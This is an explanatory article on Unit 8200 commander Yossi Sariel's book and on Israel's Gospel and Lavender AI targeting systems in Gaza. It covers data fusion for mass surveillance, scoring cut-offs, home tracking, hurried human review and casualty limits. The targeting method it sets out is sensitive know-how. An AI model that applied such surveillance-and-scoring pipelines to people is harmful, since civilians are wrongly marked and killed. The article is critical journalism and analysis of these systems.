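# Unit 8200's commanders and Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

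## Who is Yossi Sariel, and what did Unit 8200's commander want AI to do?

Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Its soldiers intercept and analyse communications, break codes and carry out cyber operations. The nearest American counterpart is the National Security Agency. Brigadier General Yossi Sariel took command of the unit in February 2021 and announced his resignation in September 2024 over the unit's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In a book he published under a pen name in 2021, he argued that people find military targets too slowly and that machines should do much of the work.

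In the Gaza war that followed the attack, journalists reported that the IDF was using two systems that resemble what he had asked for. The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Lavender, according to insiders, scores people by how likely they are to be militants, though the IDF calls it a database. Nearly everything public about the two systems comes from anonymous insiders or IDF statements, and these conflict over how much control people had over the strikes. Sariel's prewar book is evidence of what a senior intelligence officer wanted, but not of what the IDF went on to build.

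### The unit and the target bank

Unit 8200 dates from 1952 and belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate, which Israelis call Aman. It is the largest unit in the IDF, with several thousand soldiers. Most are conscripts aged 18 to 21 whom the army picks for how fast they can teach themselves. In 2014, 43 veterans of the unit signed a letter objecting to what they considered abusive collection of Palestinians' private information, and 200 other reservists signed a letter in reply.

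Soldiers may not disclose that they serve in the unit, and the commander's name is normally secret too, at least while they hold the post. Hostile intelligence services that know the name can watch, approach or hack the commander. Davies and McKernan (2024) ended Sariel's anonymity in a Guardian story, *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, which counted the commander's job among the most sensitive in the Israeli military.

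Military intelligence produces the target bank, a stock of people and places already prepared and approved for possible attack, which commanders draw on when fighting starts. Israeli officers complained after earlier rounds of fighting in Gaza that the bank had run out of targets. In his book, Sariel explains how that happens. Analysts prepare most targets before a war, but within weeks or months nobody can be sure that a given target still matters, and many targets change once the fighting begins. No number of analysts can then replace them fast enough, so hitting a new target at a chosen moment becomes a special operation that needs special resources. Sariel was writing about war in general, with Lebanon foremost in mind, but he counted Gaza among the disappointments, writing that every operation there over the previous 15 years had ended without a definitive result.

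Sariel joined the intelligence corps in 1997. He served in Unit 8200 as an intelligence and cyber officer, then as intelligence officer of Division 91, which guards the Lebanese border, and as head of the northern arena in Aman's research division. He later served as intelligence officer of Central Command, which covers the West Bank, and as head of Aman's operational division. According to the publisher's blurb for *The Human-Machine Team*, carried by the Dutch bookseller Jongbloed, he had also won the Israel Defense Prize for an AI-based counter-terrorism project. On 28 February 2021 he succeeded Brigadier General Asaf Kochan as commander of Unit 8200.

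### The argument of *The Human-Machine Team*

The book came out about three months later. In *The Human-Machine Team*, Brigadier General Y.S (2021) says he wrote it during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, so the ideas predate his command. It is a personal book, not IDF doctrine. It is also rough, with an editor's queries still in the footnotes of a circulating copy.

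Sariel bases his case for AI on a theory of how wars end. He argues that to win decisively, an army must leave its enemy worse off every day than the day before, until the enemy wants to stop. He gives no example of a war that ended this way. Air power and guided missiles now do most of this damage, and they need targets. The army therefore needs more targets each day, and it needs them "in context", which means knowing whether fighters are at the site at that moment and whether the army can strike without harming civilians.

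Sariel asks the reader to imagine having 80,000 relevant targets ready before the fighting and adding 1,500 new ones every day of it. Over 33 days, his figure for the length of the 2006 Lebanon war, that would add nearly 50,000. He argues that preparing the first 80,000 by hand would take thousands of investigators and years of work, by which time many of the results would be useless. This leads to his best-known claim, that "humans are the bottleneck". He says people slow down locating new targets, deciding whether to approve them, processing the data, and getting the intelligence to the forces that fire.

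In his book, Sariel proposes speeding up the approval of targets as well as the search for them. He counts the time people spend approving targets as part of the problem, and writes that a team of machines and investigators could "blast the bottleneck wide open".

What would open it is a "targets machine", and Brigadier General Y.S describes how to make one as a series of steps.

The first step is to gather as much data, of as many kinds, as possible. His list includes information on the battlefield and the population, visual information, cellular data, social media connections, pictures and phone contacts. The second step is to store all this so that a machine can read it and link one kind to another, which he treats as harder than the science. Elsewhere in the chapter he gives an example of a question that linked data should answer: who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a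 suspicious place, drove north within the past hour and did not sleep at home last night? No single source could answer that, so it would take intercepted calls, location records and imagery together, on a great many people who have done nothing wrong. He describes an ambition to know "everything about everyone". The Guardian has since reported that Microsoft cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services after concluding that the unit had breached the company's terms by using them for mass surveillance, including the analysis of millions of intercepted phone calls.

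The third part is the model, which turns data into a judgment. It could rely on a few strong clues from classified sources that tie a piece of information to a location. Or it could combine hundreds or thousands of weak clues, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a member of Hezbollah, getting a new phone every few months or changing address often. Sariel prefers a mixture. Analysts would build the model, perhaps with some help from a machine, and check it against a control group of known targets. He compares the process to Facebook suggesting friends.

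Sariel's worked example is the hunt for hidden rocket launchers in Lebanon, so the machine's output is a place. But the weak clues he lists are all facts about people. The machine would need little change to mark the people themselves, though he does not propose that in this passage.

After the model come training and evaluation. In training, the builders run the model over the data repeatedly and correct it, for instance if it leans too heavily on patterns in pictures. In evaluation they try it on data that it has never met. "Usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough," Sariel writes, and he leaves open what has to match what. If he means the share of the machine's suggestions that turn out to be right, then 1,500 new targets a day would include 300 to 450 wrong ones. If he means the share of known launchers that the machine manages to find, the figure tells us nothing about wrong suggestions.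 In fairness, he offers it as a test of whether a model is worth developing further, not as the standard for a strike. A round of tuning follows, in which the builders give more weight to the clues that worked. (He calls this hyperparameter tuning, a term engineers normally keep for the settings that govern how a model learns.)

The last step is prediction. Sariel uses the word as economists do, to mean filling in missing information from the information you have. The machine would use its information about Lebanon to suggest where launchers may be hidden now, rather than forecast where they will be next month.

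Sariel acknowledges some of the difficulties. Machine learning needs thousands of past cases, but every war is unique, and enemies try to make the past a poor guide. He proposes building models from the plentiful data rather than from the characteristics of earlier wars. This addresses the uniqueness of wars better than it addresses enemies' efforts to adapt. An enemy who learns that frequently changing phones attracts attention can stop doing it, leaving only other people who change phones often in the data.

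### The part left to people

Sariel writes that a machine handles large amounts of data better than any person, but cannot understand context, has no feelings or ethics, and cannot think outside the box. He leaves work that needs these abilities to people, along with decisions such as whether to go to war or seek peace. He rejects the idea of machines in control and describes machine learning as an assistant. When a person and a machine work on targets together, he writes, the results are "mutual decisions", not "machine decisions", and the team "helps monitor ethical issues".

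Brigadier General Y.S. explains how a decision can be mutual with a Talmud story about *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying in pairs. Rabbi Yohanan's study partner, Reish Lakish, answered every idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. After Reish Lakish died, the yeshiva's cleverest student took his place and answered every idea with 24 reasons why it was right. Rabbi Yohanan said he wanted to die, because this produced no new knowledge. Y.S. wants person and machine to be partners as Rabbi Yohanan and Reish Lakish were.

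This standard is demanding, because someone who merely confirms the machine's suggestions is no different from the clever student. But objecting takes time, which Sariel wants to save. The passage on the targets machine does not say how long an investigator should spend on each suggestion, what the investigator should check, or who has the final say when the two partners disagree. With 1,500 new targets a day, those details would determine whether the partnership is real. Insiders and the IDF later disagreed about them.

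Targets were the first of five uses he proposed. The others were a live picture of the enemy, modeled on the traffic app Waze; a similar picture of one's own forces; a "smart border" watched by linked sensors and drones; and messages tailored to sway particular audiences. He also expected that within five years machines would take over more than 80 percent of the work of the analysts who listen to intercepted conversations.

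Davies and McKernan call the book a blueprint for the AI systems that the IDF used in Gaza. The resemblance is clear, but the book cannot establish that anyone used it to build them. Sariel describes the targets machine as something to be built and names no system. He may have known of more than he could print, given the prize and the posts he had held.

### How the Guardian found the author

The secrecy failed because the book's electronic edition gave readers an email address that Davies and McKernan could easily trace to a Google account in Sariel's name, along with the account's unique ID and links to its maps and calendar profiles. The address on the copyright page begins with his first name. They confirmed his authorship with multiple sources and published in early April 2024, six months into the war. An IDF spokesperson replied that the address was not Sariel's personal one and was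 only for matters related to the book, without disputing that he wrote it.

The exposure came at a bad time for Sariel, amid controversy over 7 October. Boing Boing's *UK media exposes name of Yossi Sariel* (2024) quotes the reporters' description of a man said to "live and breathe" intelligence, whose time in charge had become "mired in controversy".

### The warnings before 7 October

Israel National News reported that critics in the defence establishment believed the unit's eagerness for technology had led it to neglect human intelligence and had fed the mistaken assumptions behind the disaster. "Human intelligence" usually means information from agents and informants, but the complaints about Unit 8200 also concern the people who listen and interpret. Press reports describe a reorganisation before the attack, under Sariel and other leaders, that favoured engineers and shut down groups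 whose work was not data mining.

Fabian's *'I did not fulfill my mission'* cites an August 2024 report by Israel's Channel 12 that in April 2022 the unit got hold of a document describing in detail how Hamas planned to carry out an attack of this kind, and that the unit did not send it on to the chief of staff. Other press reports say the unit stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios in 2022 because it judged the work a waste of effort. The New York Times reported that a veteran analyst in the unit warned in July 2023 of preparations for a cross-border raid, and that senior officers dismissed the warning as "totally imaginative". On 19 September 2023, less than three weeks before the attack, the unit compiled a dossier warning that Hamas was training for a large-scale invasion. Fabian writes that senior intelligence officials largely dismissed it. Channel 12 also reported that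 Sariel had "neglected" an alert system meant to warn of coming attacks.

These reports do not all support the same charge. The radios and the alert system suggest that a commander, or an organisation, let older methods of warning lapse. In the cases of the analyst and the dossier, people inside the unit had read the signs correctly, and the failure lay with those who heard their warnings and did not believe them. In the case of the April 2022 document, the unit had the information but reportedly did not send it to the top. None of the reports shows that an AI system gave a wrong answer about Hamas, or that a better one would have changed any minds.

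Sariel at first declined to resign, and in July 2024, according to Channel 12, he was telling people that doing so would amount to "cowardice". On 12 September 2024 he announced that he would resign. In a letter to his subordinates, extracts of which Israel National News published, he wrote that Unit 8200's share of the failure "is all on me". He admitted that he had not grasped how small the margin for error was on the Gaza border, and that he had not pointed out that two divisions of Hamas's Nukhba commandos were minutes from Israeli communities. He added that "you can not rely on SIGINT [signals intelligence] deterrence for operational preparedness" against an enemy who has studied Israeli intelligence, and that no one should have counted on a "golden" report arriving at the last moment to give the hour of the attack.

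Sariel is conceding a dependence on his own unit's product, not that technology had displaced people, and nothing in the published extracts concerns AI. He comes closest to defending his record when he writes in the letter that the unit had produced and distributed detailed information on Hamas's plans in the years, months, days and hours before the attack, but had not overturned basic assumptions "either within the unit or among our partners" (Fabian's translation). On this account, the unit collected what it needed to, and the whole intelligence system shared the error. His claim that the information was distributed is hard to reconcile with the report about the April 2022 document, unless it went to some recipients but not to the chief of staff.

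### After the resignation

Accounts of when Sariel left the army differ, mostly because they date different events. In September 2024 he announced that he intended to resign, and Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation, concedes intel lapses* quotes his promise to hand over command at a time set by his superiors. Calcalist's *Former Unit 8200 commander Yossi Sariel joins AI unicorn Decart* says he stepped down in December 2024, which fits a handover about three months after the announcement. The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026), summarising a report in the Israeli business daily Globes, says he retired from the IDF shortly before February 2026. This may refer to the formal end of his service, which can come well after an officer gives up a command, or the wording may be imprecise. On 23 November 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed him from reserve duty over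 his part in the failures of 7 October, which makes most sense if his regular service had already ended. Most likely, he gave notice in September 2024, left his command that December, and formally retired sometime before late November 2025.

In February 2026, Sariel and a partner, Uri David Alter, registered a company called Alma Labs, in which each holds 48.2 percent. The Yeshiva World describes Alma Labs's products as AI education platforms for middle-school pupils and training tools for teachers. Sources told Globes that the company was already talking to several government offices and might become an exclusive supplier in some of its fields.

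Later the same month Calcalist reported, and Decart confirmed, that Sariel had joined the management of Decart, an AI company that makes real-time video models and software to get more out of AI chips. Both of its founders, Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev, had served under him in Unit 8200, and investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion in August 2025. In August 2026 Eyal Eshel, whose daughter Roni was a surveillance soldier killed at the Nahal Oz outpost on 7 October, publicly attacked the appointment. Israel National News' *Murdered soldier's father slams intelligence unit commander* (2026) quotes him as saying that Sariel would be in prison in a properly functioning world, and that the inquiry into Sariel's part was one of the most disgraceful that Military Intelligence had conducted.

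The IDF said in September 2024 that Sariel's replacement would take over "in the coming period" but gave no name, and later reporting on Sariel's career does not include one. The post appears to be anonymous again, as it usually is, so there is no public statement from the unit's present commander on whether the ideas in Sariel's book still guide its work.

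## How do the Gospel and Lavender select targets?

Both systems depend on surveillance of the people of Gaza. Sariel had written that a targets machine needs as much data as possible, and a few months after his book came out he went to Microsoft for storage. According to *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation by The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021. Nadella backed a plan to give Unit 8200 a segregated area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit built an archive there of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, adding millions each day.

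Sources told the reporters that the unit had intercepted more than military servers could hold, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. The archive went live in 2022. An archive lets officers go back to the calls of someone who first comes under suspicion months later, so they don't have to choose in advance whom to listen to.

Microsoft opened an "urgent" external inquiry in August 2025 (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Microsoft launches inquiry into claims Israel used its tech for mass surveillance*). In September, it ended the unit's access to the technology over the storage of this archive (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*). Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplies other products to Israel's defence ministry, some for military purposes. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained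 to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that the processing of the calls "facilitated war crimes".

*Israel's Targeting AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists drone footage, open-source information and records of how individuals and large groups move among the data, as well as phone calls. The IDF was already using AI to produce targets in the fighting of May 2021, before the archive existed, so it must have built its first tools on other stores of data.

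### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, turns this material into recommendations of places to bomb. According to an IDF press release of 2 November 2023, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, the system extracts fresh intelligence automatically and "produces a recommendation for the researcher". The IDF says the goal is a complete match between that recommendation and the identification a person makes. Unless the person reaches a view independently, a match doesn't show that the machine is accurate, because someone who sees the recommendation first may just agree with it.

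Four weeks later, +972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel's recommendations include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. One of them said the system handles amounts of data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process". Senior Hamas officials go into the tunnels when a war starts, so the homes the system enables Israel to find and attack belong mostly to junior members.

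The Targets Administrative Division, which the IDF set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers, works with these recommendations. One of its members told +972 that they prepared targets automatically, worked from a checklist, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack. Security officials described a process with more steps to Ben Kimon (2026), in *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*. They said that intelligence staff prepare the target, an intelligence officer approves it, and then a commander in the Operations Directorate approves the strike.

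After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's training data lacked examples of what analysts had examined and rejected, because the IDF had kept only the intelligence that led to targets. A model trained only on military sites has no examples of ordinary buildings that look like them. The institute's vice president hoped that the IDF had since fixed this.

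Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the division had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the IDF had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. The daily figure covers the output of hundreds of people as well as their software, although Kochavi called the division a "machine". NPR reported that about 200 of the roughly 1,500 targets Israel struck in that fighting came from the Gospel.

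The IDF says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. The totals below for each operation come from +972 Magazine, and the daily averages are calculated from those totals.

| Operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
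| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The last figure is the number of targets struck, and nobody has published how many of them the Gospel recommended. Many came from the target bank that the IDF had built before the war. At Kochavi's figure of 100 new targets a day, the division would have added 3,500 over the same period.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI ended the shortage of targets. He cites an Israeli press account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the prime minister asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that he did not have 5,000 approved targets. A month later the shortage was over. The timing fits Ben Daniel's argument, but the IDF had also broadened what it counted as a target. It classed 1,329 of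 the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings, and it had begun to treat junior militants' homes as targets too. Looser rules would have produced more targets even with the old methods, though probably not as many or as quickly.

### Lavender

In earlier wars, the IDF reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, it applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior militants whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. Six intelligence officers who served in the war told Abraham (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that the IDF turned to software to find these junior militants.

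According to the officers, Lavender starts from people whom Israeli intelligence already regards as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learns which features they share, such as patterns of communication, and looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Somebody then chooses a cut-off score, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

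A model of this kind marks people who resemble those its builders labelled as militants. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Training on these examples would make the model more likely to mark people who communicate like rescue workers. Other sources said Lavender also marked police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

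A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the IDF also lowered the cut-off for attacks on days when it ran short of targets. According to B., Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed all the time with "where you set the bar". The 37,000 is therefore the number of people the model marked at its loosest setting, not the number of militants the IDF had found.

A private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war began that October, gives this account some support. The speaker, introduced as "Col. Yoav", was the head of Unit 8200's Data Science and AI centre, and Abraham obtained a recording and the slides. The colonel described a system that learns from lists of known militants and finds other "dangerous people" who resemble them. He said the unit had first used it in May 2021 and that it had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We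 rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". He does not name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes. The lecture is good evidence that the unit had the technique, but not of how officers used it in the war.

### From a person to a home

After Lavender marked a person, the IDF used other systems to find where to bomb them. The officers told Abraham that the IDF's surveillance systems could automatically link people in Gaza to their family homes. Officers then copied names from Lavender's lists into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs, which followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

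In the first two weeks, according to the sources, officers entered several thousand names: members of the Nukhba force, anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said the list later grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Such a strike hits the intended person only if the phone the program tracks is still his and he is still in the house when the bomb lands. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the IDF then bombed that person at home with his family. Sources also described strikes on homes where the target was absent, which happened because officers had not checked in real time whether he was there.

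### What the IDF says Lavender is

The IDF rejected much of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts must verify each target independently, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

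The officers' account is compatible with the first denial, since a list of suspects with scores is not a list of confirmed operatives. A UPI report carried by Space War questioned whether that distinction matters much when Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. But the denial about prediction contradicts the officers' account and is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture.

By 2026 the IDF was describing its use of AI differently. In September security officials told Ben Kimon that the IDF does use algorithms to "incriminate" targets, its term for establishing that someone may be attacked, but that at least two people take part each time. On 1 October the IDF replied to the documentary NAZA. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF called Lavender "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and said AI had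 never independently selected targets. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) quotes the IDF as saying that AI "does not determine" whether a person is designated as a target. A system that scores people would fit this wording, provided a person makes the designation.

The contents of the database would largely settle the dispute. If Lavender only cross-references intelligence, each entry should be traceable to a call, a document or an informant that ties the person to a militant group. If it works as the officers say, it should also hold scores for people whom no source has ever named, and there should be training examples and a record of changes to the cut-off. It could well be both, a database in which one column is a model's score, with each side describing the part that suits it. Learning how officers used it would require the target files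 from the autumn of 2023, which should show what evidence an analyst had apart from the score. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems.

### How accurate is Lavender?

The best-known figure for Lavender's accuracy comes from Abraham's sources. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged about 90 percent of the selections correct. According to the sources, the IDF then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

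A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate the rate to within a few percentage points, so sampling error matters less than what the staff were checking. Abraham says they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so an affiliated person could be a policeman or a clerk. B. took the result to mean that 10 percent were not in the military wing. If the staff counted looser ties as correct, the true share of civilians was higher. They also compared the machine's results with Israel's own intelligence files, which may contain the same mistakes. The test did not account for whether the IDF had the right phone or house, or for the relatives who would be at home.

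According to Screen Daily, NAZA describes a "15% error rate" as one that was considered acceptable. This figure is a tolerance rather than a measurement, so it does not show that Lavender became less accurate. It is also not wholly independent of Abraham's reporting, since he co-directed the film.

Applied to 37,000 people, an error rate of 10 percent would give 3,700 false positives, or people the system wrongly marks as militants. At 15 percent there would be 5,550. Nobody has published how many of them the IDF attacked. Both figures assume a constant error rate, but the rate would change with the cut-off.

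An invented example shows why. Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are militants.

| Invented figures | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Militants found | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| People wrongly marked | 950 | 2,850 |
| Total marked | 4,950 | 7,350 |
| Share of those marked who are not militants | 19% | 39% |

With the strict cut-off, the system wrongly marks only 1 percent of the 95,000 people who are not militants. But 19 percent of the people it marks are not militants, because civilians far outnumber militants. Loosening the cut-off adds 2,400 people to the list, and 1,900 of them, or 79 percent, are not militants. The strongest matches are already on the list, so each further loosening adds weaker ones.

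The reported 90 percent is the share of marked people who were militants, so it already accounts for the number of civilians in Gaza, but only at the cut-off in force when staff drew their sample. There is reason to doubt that it held at the peak, when 37,000 people were marked. At 90 percent, 33,300 of them would have been militants. In 2023, +972 reported that Israel estimated Hamas's strength in Gaza at about 30,000, so Lavender would have needed to find practically every Hamas member there and more than 3,000 from Islamic Jihad. Unless the estimate was much too low, the error rate at the peak was probably above 10 percent.

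Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) concluded that mobile phone location data is not accurate enough to inform military decisions, especially after the massive damage to Gaza's communications network. A network locates a phone largely by the masts it connects to, and with fewer masts working, the phone could be anywhere in a wider area. This inaccuracy affects Where's Daddy? and a separate tool the IDF used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. One of +972's sources said in 2023 that the IDF sometimes shelled on the basis of a "wide cellular pinpointing" to save the time needed to narrow down the location.

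Human Rights Watch also judged that the criteria inside the Gospel and Lavender are probably biased and incomplete, and that outsiders cannot scrutinise them. Its account of the two systems relies partly on press reports, so it does not independently confirm what the officers told Abraham. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch itself found what looked like operational data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, where the IDF had apparently published it by mistake. The data related to monitoring people's movements and projecting civilian harm from attacks. Human Rights Watch sent the IDF detailed questions that month and had received no answer by September. It could not document when or where the IDF had used any of the tools.

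In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that if anything the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". B. made a similar case to Abraham, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving soldiers make worse judgments than a model, but neither he nor the IDF gave an error rate for analysts working without the machine, so there is nothing to compare the 10 percent with.

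## Did people decide whom to strike?

In every published account, people approved the strikes, and the IDF does not deny that algorithms help to find targets. The insiders and the IDF disagree about how much thought people gave each strike before approving it. A hurried reviewer would pass nearly all of the system's mistakes on to the air force, including many that a careful reviewer would catch.

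### The insiders' version

In October 2023, an intelligence officer typically spent about 20 seconds reviewing a man whose score was above Lavender's cut-off before authorising the bombing, according to the officers who spoke to Abraham in 2024. Often the officer confirmed only that the person was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name meant the system had made a mistake. Nobody required the officer to look at the intelligence behind the score, and one source described his own contribution as a "stamp of approval".

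At that pace, one reviewer would clear 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Sariel had complained that people slowed down the approval of targets, and on this account they no longer did. The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but it would miss one he had given to his son or brother, which B. said was the usual mistake.

Once a tracking program reported that the man was at home, the officers needed a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians they expected the strike to kill. For junior militants, the sources said, the IDF used software instead of watching the house and counting. The software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If ten people used to live in the house and half the neighbourhood had gone, the estimate was five. This method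 may be accurate on average over many houses, but the house could have been empty or held 20 people, because displaced families move in with relatives.

If the estimate was within the limit for a man of his rank, the strike could go ahead. The sources said that, to save time, the IDF usually did not check who had died in strikes on junior militants. Without that check, the officers would not learn how often they had bombed the wrong man. The IDF, which struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, now says it assesses the aftermath of its strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

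### The IDF's version

The IDF told The Guardian in 2024 that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. Security officials told Ben Kimon in September 2026 that at least two people approve the man's case, first an intelligence officer and then an operations commander, who must also follow the fire policy in force at the time.

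Other accounts describe more people taking part. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force and legal officers are involved, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles already in flight because civilians had appeared near the target. A military official described a seven-stage process to i24NEWS. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, writes that around 100 military lawyers were reviewing proposed strikes within hours of the 7 October attack. At the early average of 429 targets a day, each lawyer would have had four or five a day to review. Legal review of every strike was therefore feasible, though the IDF has not published how many strikes the lawyers reviewed or stopped.

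But these people answer different questions. A planner chooses the weapon and the hour, a lawyer considers whether the expected harm is excessive, and a commander decides whether the strike is worth it. Unless one of them reopens the file, they all rely on the intelligence officer's word that the man is a militant. Ben Kimon reports that, according to the IDF's statement of 1 October 2026, only "authorized intelligence officers" identify targets. The seven stages may therefore include only one real check on who the man is, which the insiders say took 20 seconds.

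The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the IDF had loosened this check when the war began. According to its sources, officers had needed two pieces of intelligence from people to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the IDF cut that to one. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. If that is right, both sides' accounts may be partly true, because the IDF's replies to the documentary NAZA rely heavily on what "binding IDF directives" require, and officers can break a directive or satisfy it with very little work.

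### How many civilian deaths would the IDF accept?

Abraham's sources said in 2024 that in the first weeks of the war the IDF accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. They said it had several times accepted more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The New York Times reached similar numbers in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing dozens of military records. It reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only when they expected no civilian to be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The Times also found that on a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. The IDF acknowledged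 to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, and said its forces had followed the law.

How far these reports support each other depends on where each outlet got its evidence.

| Reporting | Evidence | Main findings on human control and civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +972 and Local Call, April 2024 | Six intelligence officers | 20-second reviews; limits of 15 to 20 and over 100 |
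| The Guardian, April 2024 | The same six officers | The same account |
| New York Times, December 2024 | More than 100 soldiers and officials; military records | The order of 7 October; a limit of 20; a few strikes endangering over 100 |
| Washington Post, December 2024 | Its own interviews; soldiers' testimony collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence | The weaker rule for confirming predictions; about 15 deaths for a junior militant |
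| NAZA, September 2026 | 24 soldiers, some of whose testimony was already published | An approval for 500 deaths; officers listening to families before strikes |

The limit for junior militants is the best supported of these findings, because the Times had records as well as witnesses. The report of a 20-second review comes from Abraham's sources, and The Guardian's article adds no others. Some insiders may have spoken to more than one outlet, but readers cannot check this while their names are secret.

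In October 2026 the IDF said its directives had never given "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as the film's figures of 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The Jerusalem Post had already reported the military's position that a formula for acceptable deaths is never meant to produce automatic approval. But a senior officer told Ben Kimon that different levels of expected civilian deaths depend on approval from senior ranks. Under such a system, a limit of 20 could let an officer approve a strike without asking anyone more senior, though it would not oblige him to strike, and the IDF's denial does not rule this out.

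### What NAZA adds

"Naza" is the IDF's shorthand for *nezek agavi*, Hebrew for collateral damage. Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor directed a film of that name, which The Guardian produced with James Wilson. It premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. They hid the soldiers' identities. They had already published some of the testimony in +972, Local Call and The Guardian, so the film does not independently confirm those articles where it repeats them.

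Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters report, describes what officers said they knew about the people inside the houses. The officers said the system drew on thousands of hacked mobile phones, and that a strike could follow as soon as a child's phone picked up somebody saying "daddy's home". One officer told the film's directors that he knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and that he then gave the clearance to bomb.

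The officer's account differs from those of 2024, in which software estimated how many people were at home. The IDF may well have listened in on some houses and estimated the number of people in the rest. If the officer's account is accurate, faster software and hurried review do not explain those strikes, because he knew a family was there and cleared the strike anyway. The directors go further and conclude that the killing of civilians was premeditated and intentional. The IDF rejects this and says an interviewee's personal view is not evidence of genocide.

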